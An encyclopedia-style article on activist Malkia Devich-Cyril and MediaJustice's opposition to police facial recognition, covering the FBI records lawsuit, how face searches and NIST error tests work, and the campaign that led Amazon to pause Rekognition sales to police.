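# Malkia Devich-Cyril and MediaJustice against police facial recognition

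## Who Devich-Cyril and MediaJustice are, and how police search for a face

Malkia Devich-Cyril (born 1974) is an American activist and writer on race, media and technology, and the founder of MediaJustice, a racial justice group in Oakland, California. Devich-Cyril, who uses the pronoun "they", led the group until the end of 2019. Both argue that police should not have any facial recognition software, which turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers of stored faces to identify someone. They say the software makes more mistakes on darker faces and would harm Black communities even if it made none. MediaJustice pressed Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its image analysis service, to police and supported local bans.

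### From the Youth Media Council to MediaJustice

MediaJustice began as the Youth Media Council, which Devich-Cyril founded in Oakland in 2001 to challenge news coverage of young people and people of colour in California. A year later, at a gathering at the Highlander Center in Tennessee, Devich-Cyril helped coin the term "media justice". The idea was that racial equality depends in part on who owns the media, who can afford a phone or an internet connection, and how the news portrays people. Few activists made that connection at the time, according to a letter to supporters from MediaJustice's board chair, Sage Crump.

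In 2008 Devich-Cyril, with Jen Soriano and Amy Sonnie, rebuilt the council as the Center for Media Justice, which took the name MediaJustice in 2019. They also co-founded a national network of local groups, which had passed 100 members by the end of that year. The centre campaigned for cheaper phone calls from prison and for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It had only 14 staff and a budget of a little over $2 million a year, so it ran most of its campaigns through the network or through coalitions with larger organisations. This often makes it hard to say how much of a result is due to MediaJustice.

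Devich-Cyril stepped down as executive director on 31 December 2019, and Steven Renderos took over the next day. Renderos had worked at MediaJustice for nine years, and the group had already described him as co-director in a 2019 press release. MediaJustice (2020) announced that Myaisha Hayes, until then an organiser on criminal justice and technology, would take over his old job of directing campaigns. Devich-Cyril became the group's first senior fellow, a role for writing and speaking. Their later work has turned largely to grief, according to Columbia University's short biography *Malkia Devich-Cyril*; their wife, the comedian Alana Devich-Cyril, died in 2018.

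### Why surveillance became their subject

Devich-Cyril's mother, Janet Cyril, belonged to the Black Panther Party and coordinated its free breakfasts for children in New York. The FBI watched her for decades. Writing under the earlier name Malkia Cyril, Devich-Cyril describes this surveillance in an essay for the collection *The End of Trust*. In the late 1970s, Janet Cyril helped direct mental health programmes in New York's jails. The FBI sent her file to the health service that employed her and to the jails' corrections officers. The health service ignored it, but the corrections officials barred her from the buildings, and she had to supervise her programmes from outside. Two weeks before she died in 2005, agents came to the house to question her about a case from the 1970s.

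Such methods were part of a larger programme called COINTELPRO, short for Counterintelligence Program. The FBI started it in 1956 to monitor and disrupt the Communist Party, and in the 1960s extended it to civil rights and Black Power groups. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr., Malcolm X, Ella Baker and the Black Panthers. The FBI used what it gathered to discredit people and break up organisations, often illegally. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry set up in 1975, condemned the programme. Because of this history, Devich-Cyril judges a new surveillance tool by first asking which agency will have it and whom that agency has watched before.

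They saw the same pattern return in August 2017, when the FBI's counterterrorism division sent more than 18,000 police agencies a report titled "Black Identity Extremists Likely Motivated to Target Law Enforcement Officers". Its analysts took six attacks on police officers, including Micah Johnson's killing of several officers in Dallas in 2016, and inferred that a shared ideology lay behind them. Devich-Cyril disputes this, writing that the attackers acted alone and had no connection with one another or with Black Lives Matter. The FBI's definition covered only people who sought their aims through unlawful force, but the analysts also treated a person's associations, online searches and "likes" as possible signs of extremism, and any protester has those.

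Devich-Cyril's chief example of the danger is Rakem Balogun, a Dallas activist whom FBI agents arrested on a gun charge in December 2017. He spent five months in jail before a judge dismissed the case. In the essay, Devich-Cyril attributes the arrest to a Facebook post that criticised police. But according to court papers that Devich-Cyril's organisation later filed, agents began monitoring Balogun after he joined a protest and posted messages of solidarity with a man accused of killing officers in Texas. Any link between the 2017 report and the case is inferred from the prosecutors' wording.

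### The lawsuit for the FBI's records

On 31 October 2018 the Center for Media Justice and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FBI for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal documents. They requested all records since 2014 that used "Black Identity Extremist" or several older labels, all records since 2014 on "extremist" violence by Black people, and all records about the public and congressional reaction to the 2017 report. Within days the FBI declined to search for the first two, saying the request was too vague. It reviewed 552 pages on the reaction to the report and released 320, with heavy redactions.

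The two groups sued on 21 March 2019. In the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2019), they asked a federal court in California to make the FBI search properly for the records, release them in full and charge no fees. They did not ask the court to stop any surveillance. In *The FBI Won't Hand Over Its Surveillance Records on 'Black Identity Extremists'*, published the day the suit was filed, Cyril (2019) wrote that the centre represented organisations which the "Black Identity Extremist" label exposed to FBI attention.

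The records came out in batches, and The Intercept's *The FBI Spends a Lot of Time Spying on Black Americans* (2019) described those the groups had by that October. Between 2015 and 2018, the FBI had opened a series of "assessments" of people it mostly called "black separatist extremists". An assessment is a preliminary inquiry that requires no evidence of a crime, but agents may use informants and physical surveillance, and supervisors may renew it without limit. The FBI redacted so much that readers could not tell whether it had opened many assessments or repeatedly renewed a few. An FBI spokesperson replied that investigations may not rest solely on activity protected by the First Amendment, and that the FBI's methods are subject to several layers of oversight.

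During the litigation, the FBI told the groups that about one million pages of investigative records might fit the request, according to the ACLU's *MediaJustice, et al. v. Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al*. It also told Congress that it had replaced the "Black Identity Extremist" label with a broader category that includes white supremacist violence. MediaJustice's *FBI Misled Congress* (2020), a press release issued after Devich-Cyril's time as director, countered that up to a third of the million pages concerned open investigations, and that the old label was therefore still in use. The page count doesn't establish this, because an investigation opened in 2016 would still contain the old term in 2020, and the request also covered files on actual violence. It does show that the FBI had put a great deal of work into the subject.

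The groups got only part of what they sued for. On 31 March 2021 the FBI (2021) sent its fifteenth interim release, which contained 105 of the 250 pages it had reviewed. By then it was supplying samples from closed files. Its page numbers had reached 8,466, so if they run consecutively, it had processed less than one percent of the million pages. The ACLU's public collection of these records, *FBI Surveillance of Black Activists* (2019), includes no later release. The ACLU's *BIE FOIA Responsive Docs* (2021) lists the case as ongoing in an undated label.

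The records that The Intercept described concern assessments and meetings with local police, not face searches, and no lawsuit described here was about facial recognition. In an interview for the same article, Hayes said police departments were buying surveillance tools in secret and with little regulation while the FBI was encouraging them to see protest as a threat. She worried that they would use the tools on activists. How justified that worry is depends partly on what a face search can do.

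### A police face search, step by step

A search usually starts with a picture of an unidentified person, called the probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software first finds the face in the picture, a step called face detection, and then rotates and scales it to a standard position. Errors can arise even at this stage, because blur, poor light or a steep camera angle removes information that no later step can restore, and an officer who edits the picture to improve it may add features the person does not have.

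Next, a neural network (a program that has learned its task from a very large number of photographs) converts the face into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. If the training photographs included few dark-skinned women, the network may produce templates that are too similar for two different dark-skinned women.

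The software then compares the probe's template with every template in a database, often of mugshots or driving licence photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. The score is not a probability, so 90 out of 100 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person, and a 90 in one company's product may not mean the same as a 90 in another's.

The software reports a possible match when the similarity score between two images is above a set level, called the match threshold. A false match occurs when the software reports that two images show the same person but they do not. A missed match occurs when the person is in the database but the score is too low. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Only better software or better pictures can reduce both at once.

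The number of false matches depends as much on the size of the database as on the threshold. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f*, and the database holds *N* faces, a search will produce about *f* × *N* false matches on average. At an error rate of one in a million, searching a database of a million faces will produce about one false match per search. The table shows an invented case of 1,000 searches of a million faces, where the person in the probe image is in the database half the time.

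| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Correct matches (of 500 possible) | 475 | 425 |
| Missed matches | 25 | 75 |
| False matches | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of reported matches that are correct | about 32% | about 81% |

The higher threshold gives the police 50 fewer correct identifications and about 900 fewer false ones. Whoever sets the threshold makes a policy choice, knowingly or not, about how to weigh those against each other. The same threshold can also work differently for different people. If the software's false match rate is ten times higher for Black women than for white men, then at a single setting, the women's false matches would resemble those in the left-hand column and the men's those in the right. Such a gap in error rates between groups is called a demographic differential.

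The software returns a list of candidates ranked by score. Some police users set no real threshold and ask for a fixed number of faces, such as the 50 closest, so they get 50 faces even if the person they want is not in the database. An analyst or detective then picks a likely candidate from the list, or nobody. The software has already selected the people who most resemble the probe image, so the wrong candidates look plausible too, which weakens this human check. A witness may later pick an innocent person from a photo line-up because the software found a lookalike.

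Police departments that use facial recognition commonly describe a match as a lead, which officers must confirm by other means before they arrest anyone. The harm from a false match depends on the detectives as well as the software. If they check where the person was at the time of the crime, the person may get no more than an unwelcome phone call, but someone can go to jail if detectives seek a warrant based on the match alone.

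### Four tasks that share a name

People use "facial recognition" for several different tasks, and an error rate measured on one does not apply to another. The search described above is one-to-many. It compares one face with every face in a database and usually returns a list of possible identities. One-to-one verification, which phones and passport gates use, compares a face with a single stored template to check that a person is who they claim to be. This is much easier because the person normally cooperates, the picture is good, and only one comparison could produce a false match.

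Live scanning is harder than either. Cameras capture the face of everyone who walks past, and the software compares each face with a watchlist. If 10,000 people pass in an afternoon and the watchlist has 1,000 faces, the software makes ten million comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million would produce about ten false alerts. Officers may also have only seconds to decide whether to stop someone. Live scanning bears most directly on protest because it can cover a whole crowd, although police can also photograph a march and run one-to-many searches on the faces afterwards.

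Gender classification software sorts a face into a category, usually male or female, without identifying the person. It doesn't need a database of stored faces or a match threshold. If a test finds that a product misjudges the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men, there is good reason to suspect that the same company's face search is also less accurate for dark-skinned women. But only a test of the search itself can measure how often it would give police the wrong name.

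## Why they say better accuracy would not remove the harm

Better engineering could in principle correct the software's extra mistakes on Black faces, but Devich-Cyril argues that police could still use flawless software against Black communities.

### The claim about errors

In May 2018 Devich-Cyril said that facial recognition algorithms "discriminate against Black faces" in an ACLU of Northern California press release, *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. Devich-Cyril repeated the charge that year in the essay for *The End of Trust*, without naming a study.

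Much of the debate then relied on two studies of gender classification, a different task from identifying someone. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited those studies as evidence against face recognition, though neither had tested it. There was also some direct evidence from the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators, who had run four one-to-one algorithms on American mugshots and found more false matches for Black people than for white people.

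Two years later, Devich-Cyril (2020) wrote in *Defund Facial Recognition*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that one study had found misidentification "up to 100 times more likely" for Black and Asian American people than for white men. They added that Native Americans had the highest rate of false matches. Devich-Cyril does not name the study, but both findings match those of Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

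NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from visas, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. The researchers compared error rates between groups at a fixed match threshold for each algorithm, because a working system normally uses one threshold for everybody. They did not use stills from surveillance video, which police often use to start a search.

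Devich-Cyril's "up to" is correct because the hundredfold figure is the top of a range. When it announced the results, NIST reported that false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The comparison was with white people in general, not white men. A reader of an essay about policing would naturally take the number to describe police searches, but it describes one-to-one matching, the task a phone or passport gate performs.

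NIST tested one-to-many searches on a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false match rates for Black women, though not with every algorithm. According to Grother and colleagues, Idemia and NEC supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups, and Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks supplied algorithms with stable false match rates. Some of the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. A police department's choice of supplier can therefore matter a great deal.

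Missed matches usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshot tests Black faces had the lowest rate. The researchers warned that this might reflect the time between photographs rather than race. If the result holds, the software is more likely both to confuse a Black person with a stranger and to find a Black person who is in the database.

None of these rates translates directly into wrongful arrests. Grother and colleagues call differences in the algorithm's false match rates between groups "immaterial" when police take a fixed number of candidates instead of setting a threshold, because the result then depends on how well a person reviews the list. This weakens the hundredfold figure as an argument against police use, but it also weakens a supplier's assurance that its algorithm treats everyone equally.

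### Newer tests and wrongful arrests

The software has improved since 2019, but the gaps remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test that searches for about 650,000 people in a database of about 350,000. In one result it highlights, searches for West African women gave false matches about 19 times as often as searches for East European women. In a better case, no other group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST says leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still spread their errors unevenly, although some developers have dealt with the problem.

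Better cameras alone would not close the gap between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting mainly causes missed matches, while false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs.

Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, gave a talk in June 2026 on whether face recognition is a solved problem. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, said a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the new picture is unmanipulated and of reasonably good quality. He listed demographics, twins and covered faces among the remaining caveats. The first condition matters most for wrongful arrests, because police cannot know beforehand whether the person is in the database.

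The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Grother's talk covers the arrests of two others, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, who, like Woodruff, are Black.

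The count of nine is a minimum, because people can report such a case only if they learn that a face search led police to them. Calculating a rate of wrongful arrests would also require the total number of searches. The Woodruff case does show that the software did not cause this much harm by itself, because a detective who had compared the footage with the woman in front of them would have had good reason to stop.

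### From slave passes to face searches

Devich-Cyril's other argument predates the error figures. In *Black America's State of Surveillance* (2015), an essay on the news site Common Dreams, they objected that journalists had discovered surveillance only when Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was spying on millions of Americans, though Black people had lived with it for centuries. Devich-Cyril cited the slave pass system, which controlled where enslaved people could go, and the laws that deputised white civilians to enforce segregation.

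Facial recognition was then only one item in a list that included drones and licence plate readers. The essay's main target was predictive policing, software that uses past data to forecast crime. Devich-Cyril argued that the data come from police who already treat people unequally, so the forecasts repeat that treatment. They cite a review in which about 75 percent of suspicious activity reports in Los Angeles concerned people of colour, but this is weak evidence because people of colour made up roughly 70 percent of the city's population. A 2012 study they cite is more relevant. It found Black defendants at least 30 percent more likely than white ones to go to prison for the same crime.

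In *The Antidote to Authoritarianism* (2017), Devich-Cyril traced facial recognition back to slavery. Their first known ancestor in the Americas was an Ashanti woman whom slave traders took to Jamaica. Devich-Cyril knows of her only through slaveholders' property records, which they consider an early form of surveillance. They wrote that slave passes, branding and lantern laws "have become" phone trackers, facial recognition and police body cameras, which serve much the same purpose.

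The most useful of these comparisons is to the lantern laws, which Devich-Cyril's 2018 essay takes from Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters*. In eighteenth-century New York, these laws required enslaved people to carry a lit lantern when they walked at night without a white person. The lantern harmed them by making them easy to see and stop, not by causing anyone to mistake them for someone else, so a brighter lantern would have done more harm. Devich-Cyril thought Rekognition would likewise make it easier for police to identify Black activists. Amazon had replied to its critics that society should not outlaw a technology because some people might abuse it. Devich-Cyril thought this assumed "a baseline of equity in this country that has never existed".

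How American authorities used earlier tools does not show what any particular police department will do with facial recognition, so the argument also needs evidence about the present. *Defund Facial Recognition* reports that police kill Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans, and that in Minneapolis they were seven times as likely to use force against Black people. Those figures measure the use of force, so a count of whom police search for with facial recognition would be more direct evidence.

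The essay's closest example of harm from accurate matches is Baltimore in 2015, where Devich-Cyril says police used facial recognition to track and arrest people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man fatally injured in custody. If so, correct matches caused the harm. Devich-Cyril doesn't say how many people police arrested this way or on what charges, and it matters whether officers were looking for someone who had thrown a brick or for anyone in the crowd with an old warrant. Devich-Cyril also writes that police cameras "equipped with facial-recognition technology" captured protesters in 2020, but this doesn't show that police ran searches on their faces. Another example, hundreds of searches by Minneapolis police and other Minnesota agencies with Clearview AI's software, dates from before George Floyd's death and the protests that followed.

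### The link to eugenics

Devich-Cyril also describes facial recognition as "rooted in" racist eugenics theories that claimed to read intelligence and character from the shape of the face and head. This is wrong as an account of how a face search works, because the software compares two faces to estimate whether they belong to the same person, and its score doesn't measure anyone's character. Eugenics and identification do share some history, since Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped develop fingerprint identification, but that doesn't make identification itself a eugenic theory.

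The comparison fits better with software that claims to read people's inner states from their faces, such as the "fear detection" that Amazon added to Rekognition. It also has some force as a warning about how police treat results, since a list of suspects can make innocent people look suspicious simply because a computer produced it. Neither point depends on the technology's origins, and the case against police use is just as strong without the claim about them.

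### What each improvement would remove

An invented example separates the harms. Suppose police search a database of 300,000 faces, and the software's false match rate for people from community A is 1 in 100,000 per comparison, whichever database face it compares them with. A search for someone from community A produces 300,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3 false matches on average. The rate for people from community B is ten times as high, so a search for one of them produces an average of 30. Police at first run 200 searches for people from each community.

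| Situation | False matches, A | False matches, B | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 600 | 6,000 | Many errors, very unequal |
| Both error rates fall a hundredfold | 6 | 60 | Few errors, still ten times as many for B |
| Error rates become equal | 6 | 6 | A few errors, shared equally |
| Police search for B five times as often | 6 | 30 | Unequal errors from fair software |
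| Software makes no errors | 0 | 0 | Police correctly identify a protester |

The hundredfold improvement prevents 99 percent of the false matches, a very large benefit to the people who would have been misidentified. NIST (2022) gives a formula for the chance of at least one false match in a single search. With a uniform rate *f* and *N* faces, that chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The improvement lowers it from about 95 percent to 3 percent for community A, and from near certainty to 26 percent for community B. Equal error rates remove the software's own bias, but when police search for people from community B five times as often, that community again gets five times as many false matches.

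In the last row, an officer photographs a march, runs a search and gets the right name, so there is no error to correct. Police can then look for an old warrant, visit the person at home or start a file. The FBI knew who Janet Cyril was when it harassed her. Better software makes this harm worse because it finds more of the people police are looking for.

NIST's formula for predicting false matches supports part of the argument. In it, the number of false matches depends on who gets searched, who is in the database, and how often the software confuses members of each group. Developers control only the last of these. The first two depend largely on police, courts and whichever agency supplies the photographs.

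The example simplifies how real systems work. False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and regional origin, so a database with many Black people gives the software more chances to confuse one Black person with another. Some search algorithms also keep their false match rate roughly constant as the database grows, so the multiplication above does not work for them.

### The case for regulated use

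The companies that sell the technology interpret the same NIST study differently. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that bias is not inherent in the technology, because search algorithms from six suppliers had undetectable differences in false matches between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association (2020) also cites Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who titled their paper on the study "The Critics Were Wrong" and claimed in its subtitle that the best algorithms are neither racist nor sexist.

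The association is right that bias is not built into every algorithm. Its other point, that many error rates are below one percent, is much less reassuring, because a tiny one-to-one error rate can grow with the size of the database. NIST gave this answer to people who reacted to its 2019 figures with "so what?" At a false match rate of one percent per comparison, a search of 300,000 faces would return 3,000 wrong people.

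Accurate software could also prevent some wrongful arrests. Without it, police still rely on witnesses and detectives to compare faces, and people are bad at this when they don't know the person. Grother considers software far better than people at matching unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. This is a good reason to want a strong algorithm if police are going to compare faces at all, but a weaker reason to let them search millions of people, because a search brings in lookalikes whom no witness would have mentioned.

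Defenders also say that face searches solve crimes. A missed match may let a guilty person escape investigation. Devich-Cyril, drawing on Ruha Benjamin, author of *Race After Technology*, answers that there are few tangible measures of whether such tools work. A list of successful searches would not settle whether they do, because detectives might have found some of those people anyway. *Defund Facial Recognition* mentions that Detroit police use the software to identify suspects in violent crimes, but does not discuss what victims, many of them Black, might lose if police stopped.

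The strongest alternative to a ban is regulation, because rules can address harms that better accuracy cannot. A law could require a warrant for each search, limit searches to serious crimes, and forbid police to search pictures of protests. It could also forbid arrests without independent evidence, which might have prevented Woodruff's arrest. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which protects that group but causes more missed matches. According to Devich-Cyril, Amazon and Microsoft wanted federal rules that would let police keep using the technology.

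Devich-Cyril once seemed closer to this position. In 2015 they asked that technology and police departments be "democratized", and in 2018 they complained, in Stanford CIS's *Amazon Pushes Facial Recognition to Police. Critics See Surveillance Risk*, that police were using facial recognition "with no regulation". That complaint doesn't prove they would have accepted regulated use, and they were already asking Amazon to stop selling to government. By 2020 they had ruled out regulated use, writing in an essay that facial recognition and similar tools "don't need more oversight, or to be reformed or improved". MediaJustice promoted the essay as a case for including a ban in the demand to defund police.

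They argue that rules work only if the people they are meant to restrain follow them. The FBI's COINTELPRO programme often broke the law, and activists learned about it partly because someone stole files from one of the bureau's offices in 1971. More recently, according to *Defund Facial Recognition*, immigration agents searched millions of Maryland driving licence photos without a warrant. People may never find out that police searched for their face, so they cannot complain if the search broke a rule.

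Police could break a ban too, but a ban is easier to check. An auditor can more easily find out whether a department has a contract for the software than whether each of a thousand searches had a proper purpose. The size of this practical advantage depends on how good the auditors are and how far a city trusts its police.

The worked example shows that accuracy alone would not make police searches fair or safe for protesters. The claim that no regulated use is acceptable also requires showing that rules will fail and that the resulting harm outweighs whatever the searches achieve, even for uses such as identifying a dead body, where police aren't looking for a suspect or tracking a protester. Devich-Cyril's 2020 essay doesn't argue those points case by case. It ends by saying that facial recognition must go "like American policing as we know it", but someone who thinks the law can keep police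 in check could accept everything the essay says about accuracy and still prefer a warrant requirement to a ban.

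## Pressure on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police

Devich-Cyril does not trust police to restrain themselves, so their strategy began with the companies that supply the police. They set it out in *Watching the Black Body*, a 2018 essay published under the name Cyril in *The End of Trust*. A surveillance programme "needs data to function", they wrote, and police get much of their data and software from private companies. Some of those companies also sell to the public, so the opinions of their customers and employees matter to them. Devich-Cyril wanted users, campaigners and employees to press these companies until they refused to help the police.

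The precedent was a campaign over Geofeedia, a product that police, security firms and marketers used to track social media posts. In 2016 the ACLU of Northern California reported that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were giving Geofeedia their users' data, and that police used it to monitor activists of colour. The Center for Media Justice joined the ACLU affiliate and Color of Change, a racial justice group, in pressing the three platforms to stop, and all three cut off Geofeedia's access.

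Rekognition was a harder target than Geofeedia. Geofeedia depended on posts that only the platforms could supply, so a few platforms could seriously damage it by refusing. A police department that loses Rekognition still has its own mugshots and can buy another company's software to search them.

### The emails and the first letter

Amazon introduced Rekognition in 2016 and soon offered it to police. On 22 May 2018, after a six-month investigation, the ACLU of Northern California released emails between Amazon employees and local law enforcement showing that Amazon had helped two early customers set up the software. According to Amazon, the city of Orlando, Florida, used it to search for people in footage from the city's surveillance cameras. In Washington County, Oregon, sheriff's deputies had a mobile app that compared any picture with the county's database of 300,000 faces. Agencies in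 California and Arizona had also shown interest.

The same day, 41 organisations, including six ACLU bodies, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, demanding that the company stop providing Rekognition to governments. In the letter, which Human Rights Watch signed and published, they relied heavily on Amazon's marketing. Amazon had advertised the software for picking out faces at crowded events, monitoring "people of interest" and searching police body camera footage. It had also given government customers free consulting and signed a secrecy agreement with one police customer. The signatories complained that Amazon put no meaningful restrictions on how governments used the product. They did not mention error rates, so a more accurate Rekognition would not have met their demand.

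In an interview the next day, Democracy Now!'s *Malkia Cyril on Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2018), Devich-Cyril did raise errors, saying that facial recognition was less accurate on darker skin and on women. They also said that Amazon was adding its computing power to police forces that were "already brutal", and objected that more than half of American adults were in a face database that police could search, whether or not they had committed a crime. Devich-Cyril credited the ACLU of Northern California with prompting the groups to act. The ACLU had done the investigation, while the Center for Media Justice was one of many signatories and Devich-Cyril was one of the campaign's public voices.

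A month later, Orlando let its test of the software end. Detrick (2018) reported in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* that civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors had criticised the programme. The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, though the headline added "For Now", so the end may have been temporary.

Amazon did not agree to stop selling Rekognition to police. It replied publicly that society should not outlaw a technology because some might abuse it. The coalition's request was narrower than a ban, since Amazon could end these sales without anyone outlawing facial recognition.

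### What the two tests of Rekognition measured

In July 2018 the ACLU produced the campaign's best-known evidence by using Rekognition to compare pictures of every member of Congress with a database it had built from 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. The software falsely matched 28 members with people in the photographs. Nearly 40 percent of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. Six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, as the ACLU of Northern California noted in *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*.

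The ACLU had used Rekognition's default match threshold of 80 out of 100. Amazon objected that this was too low for police work. It recommended at least 95, and later 99. Amazon said it had run its own test on a much larger database with the threshold set at 99 and found no false matches.

The objection has some merit, but 80 was the default setting. Detectives can also ignore a recommendation and lower the threshold when a blurred picture returns no matches. Amazon's current terms for law enforcement still set no minimum threshold.

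At the default setting, false matches would be a bigger problem in a real search than the figure of 28 suggests. Checking about 535 members against 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is a rate of about two in a million. Washington County's database was 12 times as large, so 100 searches of it would produce about 63 false matches at the same rate. The estimate is rough because it counts one false match for each misidentified member and assumes that the county's photographs were of similar quality.

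The racial gap is less certain than the errors themselves. About 11 of the 28 were people of colour, compared with the five or six expected from an even spread, but a few different results would change the ratio substantially. If Black people were overrepresented in the arrest photographs, that may also explain part of the gap, though a police mugshot database may well have the same imbalance.

The other test came from the MIT Media Lab in January 2019. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini gave Rekognition photographs of parliamentarians from African and European countries and checked whether it labelled their gender correctly. It labelled 19 percent of the women, and 31 percent of the darker-skinned women, as men, but made no gender errors with lighter-skinned men.

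This audit measured gender labelling, not identification, and Amazon objected to it on those grounds. Buolamwini answered that a company with bias in one face product should expect it in others and check them all. In a commentary excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, she also argued that police could abuse such services "regardless of accuracy". She advised Amazon to withdraw them from policing and submit its models to NIST for testing.

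Neither her point about abuse nor the coalition's letter depends on the 31 percent figure. MediaJustice later blurred the difference between labelling and identification in its May 2021 press release, *Amazon Ignores Black and Brown Activists Demanding an End to the Sale*, which gave the MIT figures directly after the claim that Rekognition "misidentifies" women and people of colour. The ACLU's test supports that claim better, even with its low threshold.

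### From the second letter to the pause

The ACLU (2019) and its partners wrote to Amazon again on 15 January 2019. The 90 signatories included several investor groups and, again, the Center for Media Justice. They could now point to the kind of opposition Devich-Cyril had hoped for, both inside and outside the company. More than 400 Amazon employees had objected to building such products, over 150,000 people had signed petitions, and dozens of members of Congress had raised concerns. Google had said in December that it would not sell a face surveillance product until the dangers were addressed.

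Amazon had meanwhile discussed Rekognition with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the FBI had been trying it out since early 2018. Biometric Update's *FBI trialing Amazon facial biometrics for video processing* reports that an FBI official, Christine Halvorsen, explained the reason for the trial at an Amazon conference. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the bureau had a petabyte of data from phones and surveillance cameras, and agents and analysts worked around the clock for three weeks to go through the video. The campaign's letters do not discuss the obvious value of software that shortens such work.

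MediaJustice says it also led a petition campaign against Rekognition in 2019 and delivered 150,000 signatures with 70 organisations. The coalition had already reported more than 150,000 signatures in January, so that figure is probably the wider campaign's total. That spring, 25 AI researchers called on Amazon to stop selling the software to law enforcement. Some shareholders filed a resolution asking the board to prohibit sales to government agencies unless a review found no risk to civil and human rights, but Amazon continued the sales.

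On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that the company was leaving the facial recognition business. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. It hoped this would give Congress time to pass "appropriate rules". It exempted organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which use Rekognition to look for trafficking victims and missing children. Microsoft then said it would not sell facial recognition to police departments until there was a federal law.

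In *Defund Facial Recognition*, written weeks later, Devich-Cyril suspected that the companies were motivated more by financial and public relations risks than by concern for Black lives. Devich-Cyril gave IBM some credit for leaving the facial recognition market altogether, but pointed out that it would keep selling predictive policing software. Microsoft had promised to stop selling facial recognition to local police, but it had never sold them any, and in 2017 it had pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft had ruled out sales to federal agencies.

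They also distrusted Amazon's decision to pause while it waited for Congress to set rules. Bezos had said in 2019 that Amazon was drafting facial recognition laws to propose to federal lawmakers, and a Microsoft employee had written a Washington State law that Devich-Cyril considered almost useless. By pausing until there were rules and helping to write them, Amazon may have been preparing to return to the market.

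### The 2021 campaign and the extension

Devich-Cyril no longer led MediaJustice by the time the one-year pause was nearing its end. Steven Renderos now led the group, with Myaisha Hayes directing campaigns, and it took a more prominent part than it had in 2018. In May 2021 it launched #EyesOnAmazon with the Athena Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 groups critical of Amazon, and planned a week of action for early June, when the pause was due to expire.

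MediaJustice and 43 other signatories wrote to Bezos and to Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, asking them to make the ban permanent. The letter cited Jassy's tweet that there would be no justice until police were held to account for killing Black people, and Bezos's statement that he was happy to lose customers who objected to his support for Black Lives Matter. The signatories argued that these statements were inconsistent with selling surveillance technology to police.

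On 18 May, about a week after the launch, Amazon extended the pause "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The Associated Press reported that the company gave no reason. MediaJustice called the extension a huge victory "for our people" but went ahead with the week of action because it had asked for a permanent ban.

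In its statement that day, MediaJustice also said that it and its allies had pressed Amazon for three years "without a response". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Devich-Cyril had quoted and rebutted Amazon's public defense of the product in 2018. MediaJustice may have meant that Amazon never answered the coalition's letters directly. The signatories had asked for a written reply in January 2019.

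### How much the pressure achieved

The campaign ran for two years before Amazon changed its policy on police sales, 16 days after Floyd's death and two days after IBM's announcement. The protests and IBM's exit therefore seem the most likely immediate causes, but the earlier work probably affected Amazon's response. Campaigners, employees, shareholders and researchers had all made the same request, so granting it was an obvious concession when Amazon wanted to show that it took police violence seriously.

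This fits Devich-Cyril's theory fairly well, since a consumer company gave way when its public position became uncomfortable. The result is harder to credit to any one organisation, because MediaJustice was one of 41 signatories in 2018 and one of 90 in 2019.

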